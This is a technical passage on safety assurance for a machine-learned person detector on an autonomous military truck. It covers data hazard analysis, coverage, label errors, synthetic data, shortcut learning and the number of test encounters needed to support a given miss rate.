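Engineers can't tell how a network will behave by reading its parameters, but they can inspect its training data. Carter, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Proposing the Use of Hazard Analysis for Machine Learning Data Sets* that control over the data and the training process "compensates for the loss" of some ordinary software checks, such as tracing detailed requirements to code. Three of the four work at the Army's aviation and missile engineering center.

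The argument for checking the training data is strongest if one treats the labeled photographs as the part of the specification that written requirements can't supply. A reviewer can count the photographs with snow in them, check the labels, and ask where each image came from. Gaps are easy to fix if the team finds them before training the network.

Even flawless training data would not determine what a network does, because training has a random element. A compiler, by contrast, produces a program that follows the logic of its source code. Carter and colleagues therefore pair their data checks with separate checks on the trained model.

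### The procedure

| Step | Check | Record | Usual way it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define operating conditions | Drivers and maintainers compare the list with where the truck will really go | Conditions, their values and their limits | The list omits something nobody thought of, such as a person's height |
| Derive data requirements | Each condition and each hazard involving the network leads to a required kind and number of images | Data requirements document | The document sets a total number of images but not what they must show |
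| Collect | The team compares deliveries with the requirements | Place, date, camera and settings for every drive | Crews photograph whatever is convenient, often in good weather |
| Label | A second group labels a random sample without seeing the first labels | Instructions, disagreements and measured error rate | Labelers overlook small or partly hidden people |
| Split | No drive appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets | The splitting rule and the files in each set | Near-identical images end up in both training and test sets |
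| Measure coverage | The team counts which combinations of conditions each set contains | Coverage table, with a decision on every gap | One photograph makes a combination look covered |
| Record provenance | Reviewers trace sample files back to their source | Origin, edits and version of every file | Developers merge in public images of unknown origin |
| Keep test data independent | Someone outside the development team controls access | Log of every use of the test set | Developers adjust the network and retest until it passes |

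The team should record the data's provenance from the first day of collection, because it may be impossible to reconstruct later. The records also help reviewers look for deliberate tampering, although a commercial vendor may refuse to share them.

Video data is easy to split incorrectly between the training and test sets. At ten images per second, a person in view for three seconds appears in 30 nearly identical images. If the team assigns images to the sets at random, almost every test image of that person will have a close copy in the training set, and the network can score well by memorizing it. Shaya (2026) avoided new random splits for this reason in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, a study of networks that identify vehicles in radar images. The Navy's level-of-rigor tasks call for setting aside random test data, which is sound if the program draws whole drives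 at random instead of single images.

### Hazard analysis of the data

A data requirement such as "500 images of people crouching" needs a reason behind it. Carter and colleagues propose to get the reasons from a hazard analysis of the data set, which the team carries out before collecting anything. One form is a data FMEA. Analysts take the system's hazards, the data requirements and the planned sources, and ask how each kind of data could be missing or wrong and what that would do to the model. For the truck, some rows might be:

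| Data failure | Likely effect on the network | Effect on the truck | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No images of people crouching at dusk | Low scores for such people | No braking | Collect them before training |
| Labelers skip people behind crates | The network learns to ignore partly hidden bodies | No braking | Change the instructions and relabel |
| Every image with a person comes from one depot | High scores for the depot, not the person | Misses elsewhere, false alarms at the depot | Photograph each place with and without people |
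| Near-copies in the training and test sets | None | Officials accept a higher risk than the one stated | Split by drive |

Carter and colleagues offer CV-HAZOP as a model. It is a list of 1,469 computer-vision hazards that experts compiled with HAZOP prompts. If the finished data set still has gaps, the team can add synthetic images or place a requirement on another part of the system. The team reports any remaining gaps to the certification authority. Under MIL-STD-882E, those gaps would belong in the hazard tracking system, where the risk acceptance authority can see them.

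Green records that the proposal was presented on 23 August 2023 and lists a data hazard assessment, a data FMEA, a data assurance assessment, and verification and validation of the data as four additions to a safety program's analyses. No one had yet tried the proposal on a real program's data. Its weak point is the column for the effect on the network, because analysts have to guess that effect before any network exists. Carter and colleagues leave the probability of each effect for later, "if the data is available."

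Civilian developers have taken a similar approach. Torc's *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025) notes that a car-industry safety standard already calls for analysis of the offline training process. *The ML FMEA in Action* (2026) adds two steps to Torc's method, one for system-level hazard analysis and one for constructing the correct answers used in training. Carter and colleagues recommend the data safety guidance of the British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), but the club still lists further detail on machine learning among its planned improvements.

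### The Navy's questions about interfaces and sources

Nagy and Sivapragasam break their check for corrupted interfaces into six questions, which the team asks about every interface that feeds a learned function:

1. Would corruption on this interface change the data enough to require extra training?
2. If so, would the training data have to become much more complex, or come from different sources?
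3. Will developers consider the corrupted cases when they choose an algorithm?
4. Will the team need many more training examples?
5. Will it be hard to create or find enough of them?
6. Is the team confident that these examples represent the real effects of the corruption?

If a camera cable loses the lower half of an image, the team can imitate the fault by blacking out the lower half of each stored photograph, so question 5 is no obstacle. Question 6 is harder because a failing cable might also repeat or smear rows, and the team won't know until it records a real failure.

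The study also distinguishes three types of training data source: several sources that each supply one or more attributes, a single source that supplies them all, and a combination of the two. In each case, the training input has to replicate the input the function will receive in service. If the truck's network used both camera images and scanner distances, pairing images from one drive with distances from another would train it on scenes that never happened.

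The worked example is a classifier that selects a model for the delivery robots' mission planner. It sorts 17 attributes into five classes with naive Bayes, a method that multiplies simple probabilities:

P(class | x₁, …, x₁₇) ∝ P(class) × P(x₁ | class) × … × P(x₁₇ | class)

Nagy and Sivapragasam chose this model to keep attention off the algorithm, but the choice makes missing data look easier to handle than it is. If a sensor fails, engineers can leave its factor out of the product, but a vision network has no separate factor for the lower half of an image, so they can't leave out a missing region in the same way.

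The team also used 15,000 training samples for two other algorithms. Even if each of the 17 attributes had only two possible values, there would be 131,072 combinations, so the samples could include at most about 11 percent of them. Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend working out how many configurations exist and how many the training covered.

### Measuring coverage

The truck's team might choose five operating conditions with four values each:

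| Condition | Values |
|---|---|
| Light | Day, dusk, night, low sun |
| Weather | Clear, rain, fog, snow |
| Posture | Standing, crouching, lying, carrying a load |
| Clothing | Uniform, reflective vest, poncho, civilian clothes |
| Background | Road, grass, woodland, depot |

These make 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. At 100 photographs each, the team would have to stage 102,400 photographs.

An easier target is to include every pair of values, such as snow with a poncho. There are 10 ways to choose two of the five conditions and 16 pairs of values for each choice, which gives 160 pairs. One scene contains 10 pairs, so the team needs at least 16 scenes, and a well-chosen set of 16 is enough. At 100 photographs per scene, that is 1,600 photographs.

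The 16 scenes contain only 160 of the 640 possible combinations of three values, so a hazard that depends on three conditions at once has a three-in-four chance of being absent. For example, the plan may show someone crouching at dusk, someone in a poncho at dusk, and someone crouching in a poncho, but never someone crouching in a poncho at dusk. Covering every combination of three would take 64 scenes, still only a sixteenth of the full 1,024.

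In *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness*, a report for the Department of Defense's operational test office, Freeman, Adams and colleagues (2024) apply this measure to simulated radio signals. They define coverage as the share of possible combinations that appear in the data at least once. Two of their data sets had 1.1 million samples each, but one covered all pairs and the other only 17.5 percent of them. A contractor's statement that it trained on a million images is therefore weak evidence of coverage.

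A related measure, the set difference, is the fraction of pairs in the test set that never occur in the training set. Suppose the truck's test photographs contain 130 of the 160 pairs, and 13 of those never occur in training. The set difference is 13/130, or 0.1. At 0, the test contains no new pairs, and at 1, every pair is new. Freeman and colleagues compared a model tested at 0 with one tested at 1, and the second did worse. That is only one comparison on simulated signals, but it gives reviewers a good reason to ask for the set difference alongside any test score.

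Filling most of the gaps in training data can make the remaining ones worse. Shaya trained networks on radar images of 40 vehicle types. When the test angle was 45 degrees from the nearest training angle for every type, accuracy was 22.4 percent. When most types had training images at the test angle, accuracy on the types without them fell to 9.0 percent, because the networks assigned most images of those types to the ones they had seen at that angle. If the truck's snow photographs mostly show empty roads, the network could similarly learn to treat snow as a sign that nobody is there.

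The measure also depends on which conditions are listed. The five above don't include the person's height, so a data set with no children could still reach full coverage.

### How often labels are wrong, and what it costs

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong across ten popular test sets. An error rate like that could obscure the 1 percent miss rate that the truck's team is trying to measure.

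Pedestrian labels can be much worse. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, rechecked about 1,500 street images from KITTI, a public data set for self-driving research. The images had 896 original pedestrian labels, and the recheck found 384 errors: 228 people with no label and 156 with badly placed boxes. Automated tools for finding such errors missed up to 66 percent of them, and cheap relabeling introduced more errors than it removed.

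*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), by the same group, relabeled four data sets. Missing objects were the most common error overall, and wrong classes were rare. A detector trained on KITTI's original labels scored 74.7 out of 100 against those labels but 26.7 against the completed ones. Part of that drop comes from areas that the original labelers had deliberately marked to be ignored. A general-purpose detector's score rose from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because it had been finding real objects that were missing from the old labels and so counted as false alarms. The ranking of detectors stayed largely the same, which is reassuring for researchers who want to pick the best one, but a safety engineer needs the miss rate itself.

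For the truck, suppose the network misses 100 of 10,000 test images that labelers marked as containing a person. Labelers overlooked the person in another 500 images, and the network misses 200 of those. The true miss rate is 300 in 10,500, or about 2.9 percent, rather than the measured 1 percent. The 300 overlooked people whom the network detected would count as false alarms.

The effect of errors in the training labels is harder to predict. In *Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise* (2024), raising the level of missing labels to 60 percent lowered a detector's score by less than 2 points, while 30 percent noise in the boxes nearly halved it. But *Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage for Trauma Patients* (2024) found that missing labels were the most damaging kind of error in brain scans. *FMG-Det* (2025) found that box errors do more harm when training data is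 scarce, as it often is in defense programs, and *Universal Noise Annotation* (2023) found that most newer detection methods tolerate errors better. The truck's team can't use any of these results to set its own tolerance for label errors. It could delete a tenth of its own labels, retrain, and measure how much the miss rate changes on carefully checked test images.

### Synthetic images

Synthetic images come with exact labels and can fill rare combinations cheaply. However, *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) reports that detectors trained on synthetic images often do significantly worse on real ones, because the objects, weather, backgrounds and sensors differ. *Exploring the Impact of Synthetic Data for Aerial-view Human Detection* (2024) calls this gap the biggest obstacle to using synthetic data to train models that detect people from the air.

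In *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026) generated 20,000 thermal-looking scenes, placed model drones in them, and added noise and blur. Detectors trained only on these scenes generalized poorly to real thermal cameras. Training on the scenes first and then on 100 real images helped, but the scenes did not replace real data from the same kind of sensor. The image generator imitated the look of thermal pictures without modeling heat, so detectors trained on a more physical simulation might generalize better.

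The truck's coverage table should therefore count real and synthetic images separately. If the only images of a person in a poncho at dusk are synthetic, the team still needs to collect real ones with the truck's own camera. The final test set should contain only real images.

### Correct labels and the wrong lesson

A network can learn something its developers never intended, even from data with no label errors. MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, has served as a benchmark for more than 25 years. Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every image, leaving a thin frame of ground, and trained a network on what remained. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) traces the problem to nonrandom collection conditions, which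 made the background texture differ by vehicle type.

This shortcut fails when the background changes. On a newer set of 40 civilian vehicles, Shaya's network scored 96.8 percent on held-out images from the scenes in its training data and 22.8 percent on new scenes. Training and testing it on images that showed only the vehicle raised its score on new scenes to 30.8 percent, so the background had caused some of its errors. A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied even more on the background in the standard tests, although its ordinary scores there were about the same.

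A data check can catch some shortcuts in advance. If the truck's team adds "person present" to its list of conditions, pairwise coverage will require photographs of every background both with and without people. The number of photographs with and without people should also be similar for each background, since one photograph of an empty depot would not balance a thousand of a crowded one. This works only for backgrounds and other clues that the team has listed. If crews used one camera for the staged scenes with people and another for empty roads, the network could learn to tell the cameras apart instead of detecting people.

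With good records, a program can show which situations the training images include, how accurate the labels are, and whether the test images are independent. That is valuable evidence for a substitute task at SwCI 1. But many networks can fit the same images, so the records can't show which features this one uses. To find out, the team has to test the trained network, for example by erasing the people from its test photographs. If the score for "person present" stays high, the network is responding to something other than the person.

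## Estimating how often the component will fail

Under MIL-STD-882E, a program can't rate software by probability alone, but to use the risk matrix it still needs a probability for the collision. The most direct way to get one for a learned component is to test the trained network on new encounters.

Since a frozen network's answers are normally repeatable, the randomness has to come from the images. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* defines the failure probability as

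P(failure) = Σ e(x) P(x)

where P(x) is the probability that input x occurs in service, and e(x) is 1 if the network gets that input wrong and 0 if it doesn't. An estimate therefore applies only to one network in one set of operating conditions, which determine P(x).

For the truck, one demand is one encounter with a person in its path. A miss means the network fails to detect the person in time for the truck to stop. The 1 percent miss rate in the earlier examples was a share of images, so it can't be used as a miss rate per encounter.

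### How many encounters a claim requires

Suppose that the network misses a person with probability p in each encounter, and that the misses are independent. The chance of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is 5 percent or less, a network as bad as p would rarely get through the trial, and engineers can claim with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below p:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

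To show with 95% confidence that the component misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters requires 2,995 test encounters without a miss. To show fewer than 1 in a million requires about 3 million. If the test plan allows one miss, the requirement rises to about 4.74/p, where p is the claimed limit on the miss rate. For the 1 in 1,000 claim, that is about 4,740 encounters. Allowing two misses raises the requirement to about 6.3/p.

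A good network can still fail such a trial. Suppose the program needs a miss rate below 5 in 100,000 and so runs 60,000 encounters. A network with a true rate of 1 in 100,000, five times better than required, would miss at least one person in 45 percent of such trials. If the team allowed one miss and ran 95,000 encounters, the same network would fail about 25 percent of the time.

The team must choose the number of allowed misses before the trial and report every attempt. Suppose it retrains the network after each failed trial, but the true miss rate stays at 5 in 100,000. Each trial has a 5 percent chance of finishing with no misses, so after 14 attempts the chance that at least one has passed is slightly more than half. A reviewer who saw only the passing trial would think the network had met the requirement.

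### From a miss rate to a mishap probability

Assume that the truck has 2,000 encounters in its life, that the laser scanner fails to stop it in 1 of every 100 encounters that the network misses, and that every remaining failure kills someone. If the network's miss rate per encounter is q, the probability of a fatal collision during the truck's life is

1 − (1 − 0.01q)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 20q

With a miss rate of 1 in 100, the result is about 0.18, which is probability level A. For the result to fall below 1 in 1,000, where level D begins, the miss rate must be below 5 in 100,000, and the team needs about 60,000 encounters without a miss to show this. For the result to fall below 1 in a million, where level E begins, the team needs about 60 million encounters without a miss.

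The team also needs evidence for the scanner's figure of 1 in 100. A run of 299 encounters without a failure would support it with 95 percent confidence, but combining two claims at that level guarantees only 90 percent confidence in the result. To keep 95 percent overall, the team could show each claim with 97.5 percent confidence, which takes about 74,000 such encounters for the network and 368 for the scanner.

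Those 368 encounters should be ones that the network misses, because a common cause such as fog can make both sensors fail. If the scanner fails in 10 of every 100 such encounters, the network's permitted miss rate falls tenfold and the trial grows to 600,000 encounters. A network good enough for the truck will produce very few misses on which to test the scanner. Testers could stage conditions known to defeat the network, or test the scanner on people whom an earlier, weaker version of the network missed. Testing the two sensors only as a pair would avoid the assumption about how they fail together, but the team would then need 6 million encounters for level D.

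### Video frames and independent trials

A camera taking ten images per second produces 60,000 images in 100 minutes. Most are near-copies of others, so they contain much less information than 60,000 encounters. Statisticians often adjust for this by dividing the sample:

effective sample = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of images, m is the number per encounter, and ρ is the correlation between the network's results on two images from the same encounter. With 30 images per encounter and a correlation of 0.9, the divisor is 27.1, so 60,000 images from 2,000 encounters count as about 2,200 independent images. The formula is an approximation for rare failures. Even with no misses, such a sample can support a claim of a miss rate no lower than about 1.4 in 1,000, which is 27 times the truck's limit.

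Whole encounters can also be correlated. Suppose testers stage 60,000 encounters in groups of 100, each group with the same person in the same field. If the correlation between results within a group is 0.1, the trial is equivalent to about 5,500 independent encounters. A test report should therefore state how many people, places and days the trial included.

The aircraft braking example in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* depends heavily on independence. The aircraft's safety assessment allows the learned component to miss a no-entry sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The component examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six, so it fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the network misses each image independently with probability p, the chance of this is

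Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

This equals 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124, and the paper sets the limit on p at 0.1 to leave a margin. A network that misses a tenth of all images could therefore meet the 2-in-10,000 target. But if the network always got either all 12 images right or all 12 wrong, it would miss the sign in a tenth of taxi operations, 500 times the allowed rate.

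The paper acknowledges that video frames aren't independent. It uses the formula only to set requirements, and calls for verification with realistic, correlated sequences. It also calculates how many independent samples would pin down the network's error rate, using a general bound:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

At least 26,393 samples are needed for a tolerance ε of 0.012, half the gap between 0.124 and 0.1, and a probability δ of 0.001 that the estimate is off by more than ε. Testing on these samples would check the rate per image but not whether the misses cluster, so a network could pass and still exceed the allowance. About 15,000 independent taxi operations without a missed sign would test the allowance directly.

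### Why very low rates are out of reach

Two papers from 1993 set out the classic limits on estimating failure rates by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered an aviation requirement that a system have a 1 in a billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, testing one copy of the system would take about 1.14 million years to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies would take 114 years.

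Finding and fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to failure data from six programs whose reliability improved as programmers removed bugs. They projected that finding the last bug that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Butler and Finelli wrote about failure rates below 1 in 10 million per hour, which they called "ultrareliability". Over a truck's life of 5,000 hours, a mishap probability of 1 in a million is 2 in 10 billion per hour, so level E is well inside that range. A probability of 1 in 1,000 is 2 in 10 million per hour, just outside it.

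Their calculations are more encouraging for systems that act rarely in service but that testers can exercise quickly, such as the truck. It meets a person about once every 2.5 hours, but testers might stage one encounter a minute. At that rate, 60,000 encounters would take 1,000 hours, and 60 million would take 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treats the unknown failure rate as uncertain and updates a prior belief about it as results come in. If the assessor starts with no useful belief, and the system runs for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

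t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance of another failure-free period as long as the last one is therefore only 50 percent. After 60,000 clean encounters, the truck's network has about a 97 percent chance (60,000 in 62,000) of completing the next 2,000 without a miss. Taking the scanner into account, the mishap probability is about 3 in 10,000. The earlier figure of 1 in 1,000 is higher because it is an upper limit at 95 percent confidence. The risk acceptance authority should know which kind of figure the program is quoting.

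A developer's past success is limited evidence that its next component will meet its target. By a similar calculation, Littlewood and Strigini found that after n successes in n projects, the expected chance of success on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company whose last eight detectors all met their targets would have a 90 percent chance of success with the ninth, assuming the projects are alike.

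They advised designing systems that don't need such reliable software. They cited guidelines for the British nuclear industry, under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. If the truck's program adopted that limit for its network, the lifelong mishap probability would be 1 in 500, level C, no matter how many tests the network had passed. The program would need a better backup to reach level D.

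In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that the limit depends on the system and the evidence. They deny that their 1993 paper set a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, although writers often cite it for one. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

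### How much testing prior evidence can save

An assessor usually has some useful belief about a component's reliability before testing it. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) lists possible grounds for confidence, including successful operation elsewhere, detailed analysis of parts of the code, and the quality of the development process. Such evidence seldom justifies a complete probability distribution over all possible failure rates. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor therefore states only what the evidence supports and uses the least favorable distribution that fits. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) calls this distribution the "worst case" prior.

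Suppose the truck's assessor has confidence θ that the miss rate is no higher than ε, and wants to show that it is no higher than b. In the worst case, the rate is exactly ε if the assessor is right and just above b if not. After n independent encounters without a miss, confidence in the claim is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

With b at 5 in 100,000 and ε ten times lower, the formula gives these requirements for 95 percent confidence:

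| Confidence before testing | Encounters without a miss |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 65,000 |
| 80 percent | 35,000 |
| 90 percent | 17,000 |

An assessor who starts with 50 percent confidence needs no fewer encounters than the 60,000 in the simple calculation. Starting at 90 percent cuts that number by almost three-quarters, but the assessor must then justify being 90 percent sure of such a low rate before the trial. Code analysis can't justify that confidence in a neural network. An earlier version's service record on the same routes might justify some of it, although retraining makes that record less relevant. The team also can't use the same test results both to set θ and to update it.

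The worst case depends on the claim, so an assessor can't reuse a "conservative" distribution from one claim for another. If the assessor starts at 80 percent and the network completes 60,000 encounters without a miss, the method of Salako and Muhammad gives at most a 1.3 percent chance of a miss in the next 2,000. The least favorable distribution here puts the assessor's remaining doubt at a miss rate of about 2.3 in 100,000, whereas the table's calculation put it just above 5 in 100,000.

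All of these savings assume that test results are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop that assumption and use a model in which a failure can make the next one more likely. They find that testing is futile if the assessor starts with too little confidence, because even good results will eventually lower it. They also find cases in which a record with no failures gives less confidence than a record with some.

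Suppose the truck's network detects everyone in summer but misses many people in winter. A summer trial of any length could pass without a miss, so its length is little evidence of the yearly miss rate. A few isolated misses spread through the trial would at least be evidence that failures don't all come together in one season. The remedy is to spread the trial over the conditions that might cause failures to cluster.

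### Whether the trial resembles service

Every calculation so far assumes that the test encounters come from the same mix that the truck will meet in service. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between the error that remains when test and service data come from the same source and the extra error that appears when they don't. A larger trial of the same kind gives a more precise measure of the remaining error but can't reveal the extra error.

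Staging makes the problem worse. Having people step in front of a moving truck 60,000 times would be too dangerous, so testers would use dummies for most encounters, and the network may detect dummies more or less reliably than it detects people. Natural encounters avoid this, but they happen once every 2.5 hours, so collecting 60,000 would take 150,000 hours of driving.

Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, reviewed research on such problems for the US Navy. Their review is qualitative and gives no failure rate for a risk matrix, but it explains why a measured average is usually optimistic. One reason is that good results on common cases hide bad results on rare ones. Suppose the truck's 60,000 clean encounters include only six with children. Six successes are compatible with a miss rate for children as high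 as 39 percent, so the overall result provides almost no information about the risk if the truck later drives past a school.

Kroll and Berzins recommend reporting error rates separately for each group that matters, and stress that only people who know the application can choose the groups. Separate rates also prevent a mistake in comparing networks:

| | Misses by day | Misses at dusk | Overall |
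|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 90 of 9,000 (1 percent) | 100 of 1,000 (10 percent) | 1.9 percent |
| Network B | 5 of 1,000 (0.5 percent) | 720 of 9,000 (8 percent) | 7.3 percent |

Network B is better in both kinds of light. It looks much worse overall because testers tried it mostly at dusk.

Researchers have measured large drops in performance when conditions change. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt two standard image test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy still fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one and 11 to 14 on the other. Kroll and Berzins interpret poor results on rebuilt test sets as a sign that developers had fitted their models to the old ones, but Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

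Weather can reduce performance more. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) added effects such as snow, fog and blur to images and found that standard detectors kept only 30 to 60 percent of their original performance. Shaya's radar classifier lost even more performance when only the background scene changed.

A modest share of encounters in bad conditions is enough to change the truck's rating. Suppose the miss rate is 5 in 100,000 in clear weather and 5 in 1,000 in snow, and a tenth of encounters happen in snow. The average miss rate is about 5.5 in 10,000, and the probability of a mishap over the truck's life is about 1 in 90. That is level B, although the clear-weather trial put the truck at the edge of level D.

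Conditions also change after a trial ends. Kroll and Berzins describe hospital software that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Tools that worked well at first became less useful over time in the same hospital, or worked less well in another. Replacing the truck's camera with one that has a different lens could have a similar effect, so the program should treat the replacement as a change to the operating conditions and repeat at least part of the trial.

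In *Weapons Systems Safety when Deploying AI Technology*, Berzins (2021) points out that almost all risk analysis assumes a probability that stays constant over time, whereas hostile action is much more likely in a conflict than in peacetime. Berzins's team found no method of risk analysis that allows for this. Until one exists, the truck's program could at least estimate separate probabilities for peacetime and wartime use, so that years of peacetime driving don't lower the wartime estimate. Deliberate attacks are even harder to include, because an enemy who looks for images that fool the network isn't sampling from P(x).

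### Simulation as evidence

At ten simulated encounters per second, one computer could run 60 million in about 70 days. Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. They argue that the limit then comes from doubts about the test setup, including whether it correctly classifies each result as a pass or a failure.

Even a small doubt about the simulator's realism can dominate the estimate. Suppose the simulated trial supports a mishap probability of 1 in a million, but engineers are only 99 percent sure that the simulator is realistic. If it isn't, they think the real miss rate could be 1 in 1,000, which gives a lifetime mishap probability of 0.02. The combined probability is about 0.01 × 0.02, or 2 in 10,000, which is level D. Running more simulated encounters won't improve that level.

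The team can compare the simulator with reality by staging the same encounters in both. If the results agree in all 2,000 pairs, the team can claim with 95 percent confidence that they disagree in fewer than 1.5 of every 1,000 encounters. In the worst case, every disagreement would be a person whom the network detects in simulation but misses on the road. Without further argument, the team therefore can't use the simulator to claim a real miss rate below 1.5 in 1,000. Lowering that limit requires proportionally more paired encounters, just as it would in real testing.

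Kroll and Berzins raise a related problem with rare military events. A system that looks for periscopes will have many pictures of empty ocean and few of enemy periscopes. Simulation can supply more periscope pictures, but nobody can ensure that they match what will appear in a future conflict. Simulation is still useful for finding failures, because a miss in simulation gives testers a specific scene to try with the real truck.

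### Newer ways to stretch the evidence

*Importance sampling* concentrates tests on dangerous cases, then weights the results by how common those cases are in service. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated traffic to create dangerous situations more often and reported that testing was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary driving.

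The gain from importance sampling depends on knowing which cases the network fails on. Suppose 1 encounter in 1,000 involves someone crouching at dusk. Testers stage 5,000 of these and 5,000 ordinary encounters, and the network misses 100 people in the first group and none in the second. The dusk cases contribute 0.001 × 0.02, or 2 in 100,000, to the overall miss rate, which is within the truck's limit. But 5,000 ordinary encounters without a miss only rule out a miss rate above 6 in 10,000, which is 12 times the limit, so the tests don't show that the network meets the limit once the cases that the testers didn't suspect are included.

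*Conformal prediction* uses a separate set of examples to choose the score threshold. The team records the network's score in n new encounters with people and sets the threshold at the lowest score. If the next encounter comes from the same mix, the probability that its score falls below the threshold is at most 1/(n + 1). About 20,000 encounters would therefore lower this limit to the truck's figure of 5 in 100,000. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* cites work by Scheerer and colleagues that uses conformal prediction to set lower bounds on a network's reliability.

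The method requires a third of the usual 60,000 examples, partly because its guarantee is weaker. The guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of examples, and the team can't tell whether its own set was a lucky one. The threshold may also be so low that the truck often brakes for shadows. The guarantee no longer applies once the mix of encounters changes.

*Out-of-distribution detection* is meant to address that last problem. A monitor looks for images unlike the training data, and the truck slows down or stops when the monitor finds one. The network's own score is a poor guide because, as Mohseni and colleagues report, such scores don't fully represent a network's uncertainty. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that under some conditions no algorithm can learn to detect out-of-distribution inputs reliably.

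Even a good monitor may not lower the miss rate enough. If 1 percent of encounters are unfamiliar and the network misses a tenth of the people in them, these encounters alone add 1 in 1,000 to the miss rate. A monitor that detects 90 percent of these encounters reduces this to 1 in 10,000, which is still twice the truck's limit. Testers can also measure that detection rate only on the kinds of unfamiliar images they have thought of.

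### The levels that testing can support

For the truck, with a scanner that fails 1 time in 100 and one staged encounter per minute, the requirements are:

| Lifelong mishap probability | Level | Highest miss rate | Encounters without a miss | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | B | 5 in 1,000 | 600 | 10 hours |
| Below 1 in 100 | C | 5 in 10,000 | 6,000 | 100 hours |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | D | 5 in 100,000 | 60,000 | 1,000 hours |
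| Below 1 in 1 million | E | 5 in 100 million | 60 million | 114 years |

Most serious programs can reach level C, but a Catastrophic hazard at level C is still a High risk. Reaching the top of level D, which would lower the risk to Serious, takes about six months of full-time work with one truck, an independent backup, and a trial that covers the encounters the truck will have in snow, at dusk and with children. A program that claims level D from a video data set alone has almost certainly counted images as encounters. Testing the network can't support a claim of level E for the truck as designed.

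Changing the design is a cheaper way to lower the probability. Suppose the program fences most of the route, so that the truck encounters 20 people over its service life instead of 2,000, and adds a second sensor that reduces the backup's failure rate to 1 in 1,000. The probability of a mishap over the truck's life is then 0.02q, and the highest miss rate allowed for level E rises from 5 in 100 million to 5 in 100,000. The team could support level E with the same 60,000 encounters that previously supported only level D, plus about 3,000 to test the improved backup.

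## Deciding whether a misclassification is a software fault

Suppose the truck's testers stage 500 encounters, and in one of them the network never detects a soldier crouching beside a crate. The laser scanner stops the truck in time. The team must file a problem report and state whether the cause was a software defect. The answer can affect when the team may close the report, what risk level it records, and who pays for any retraining.

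### Fault, error and failure

People often use "fault" loosely for anything that goes wrong. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, separate three things:

- A failure is an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service.
- An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure.
- A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. It can lie dormant until an input activates it.

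In the trial, the fault would be whatever in the parameter file gives some crouching people low scores. It was dormant until the camera recorded this soldier. The image then produced wrong values inside the network (the error), and the network failed when it passed a low score to the braking code. The truck itself did not fail, because the scanner stopped the truck. Strictly speaking, a misclassification is a failure of the network and a fault in the truck. The dispute is about whether the network contained a fault that its developer should have removed.

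The answer depends partly on how failure is defined. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by the system's function, even where the specification describes that function badly. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that standards define terms like "failure" differently. It adopts the definitions in ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, under which a system also fails if it can't perform "within specified limits". If the contract allows one miss in 1,000 encounters, the network failed in its function when it missed the crouching soldier, but it may still be within its specified limits.

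### The wording of MIL-STD-882E

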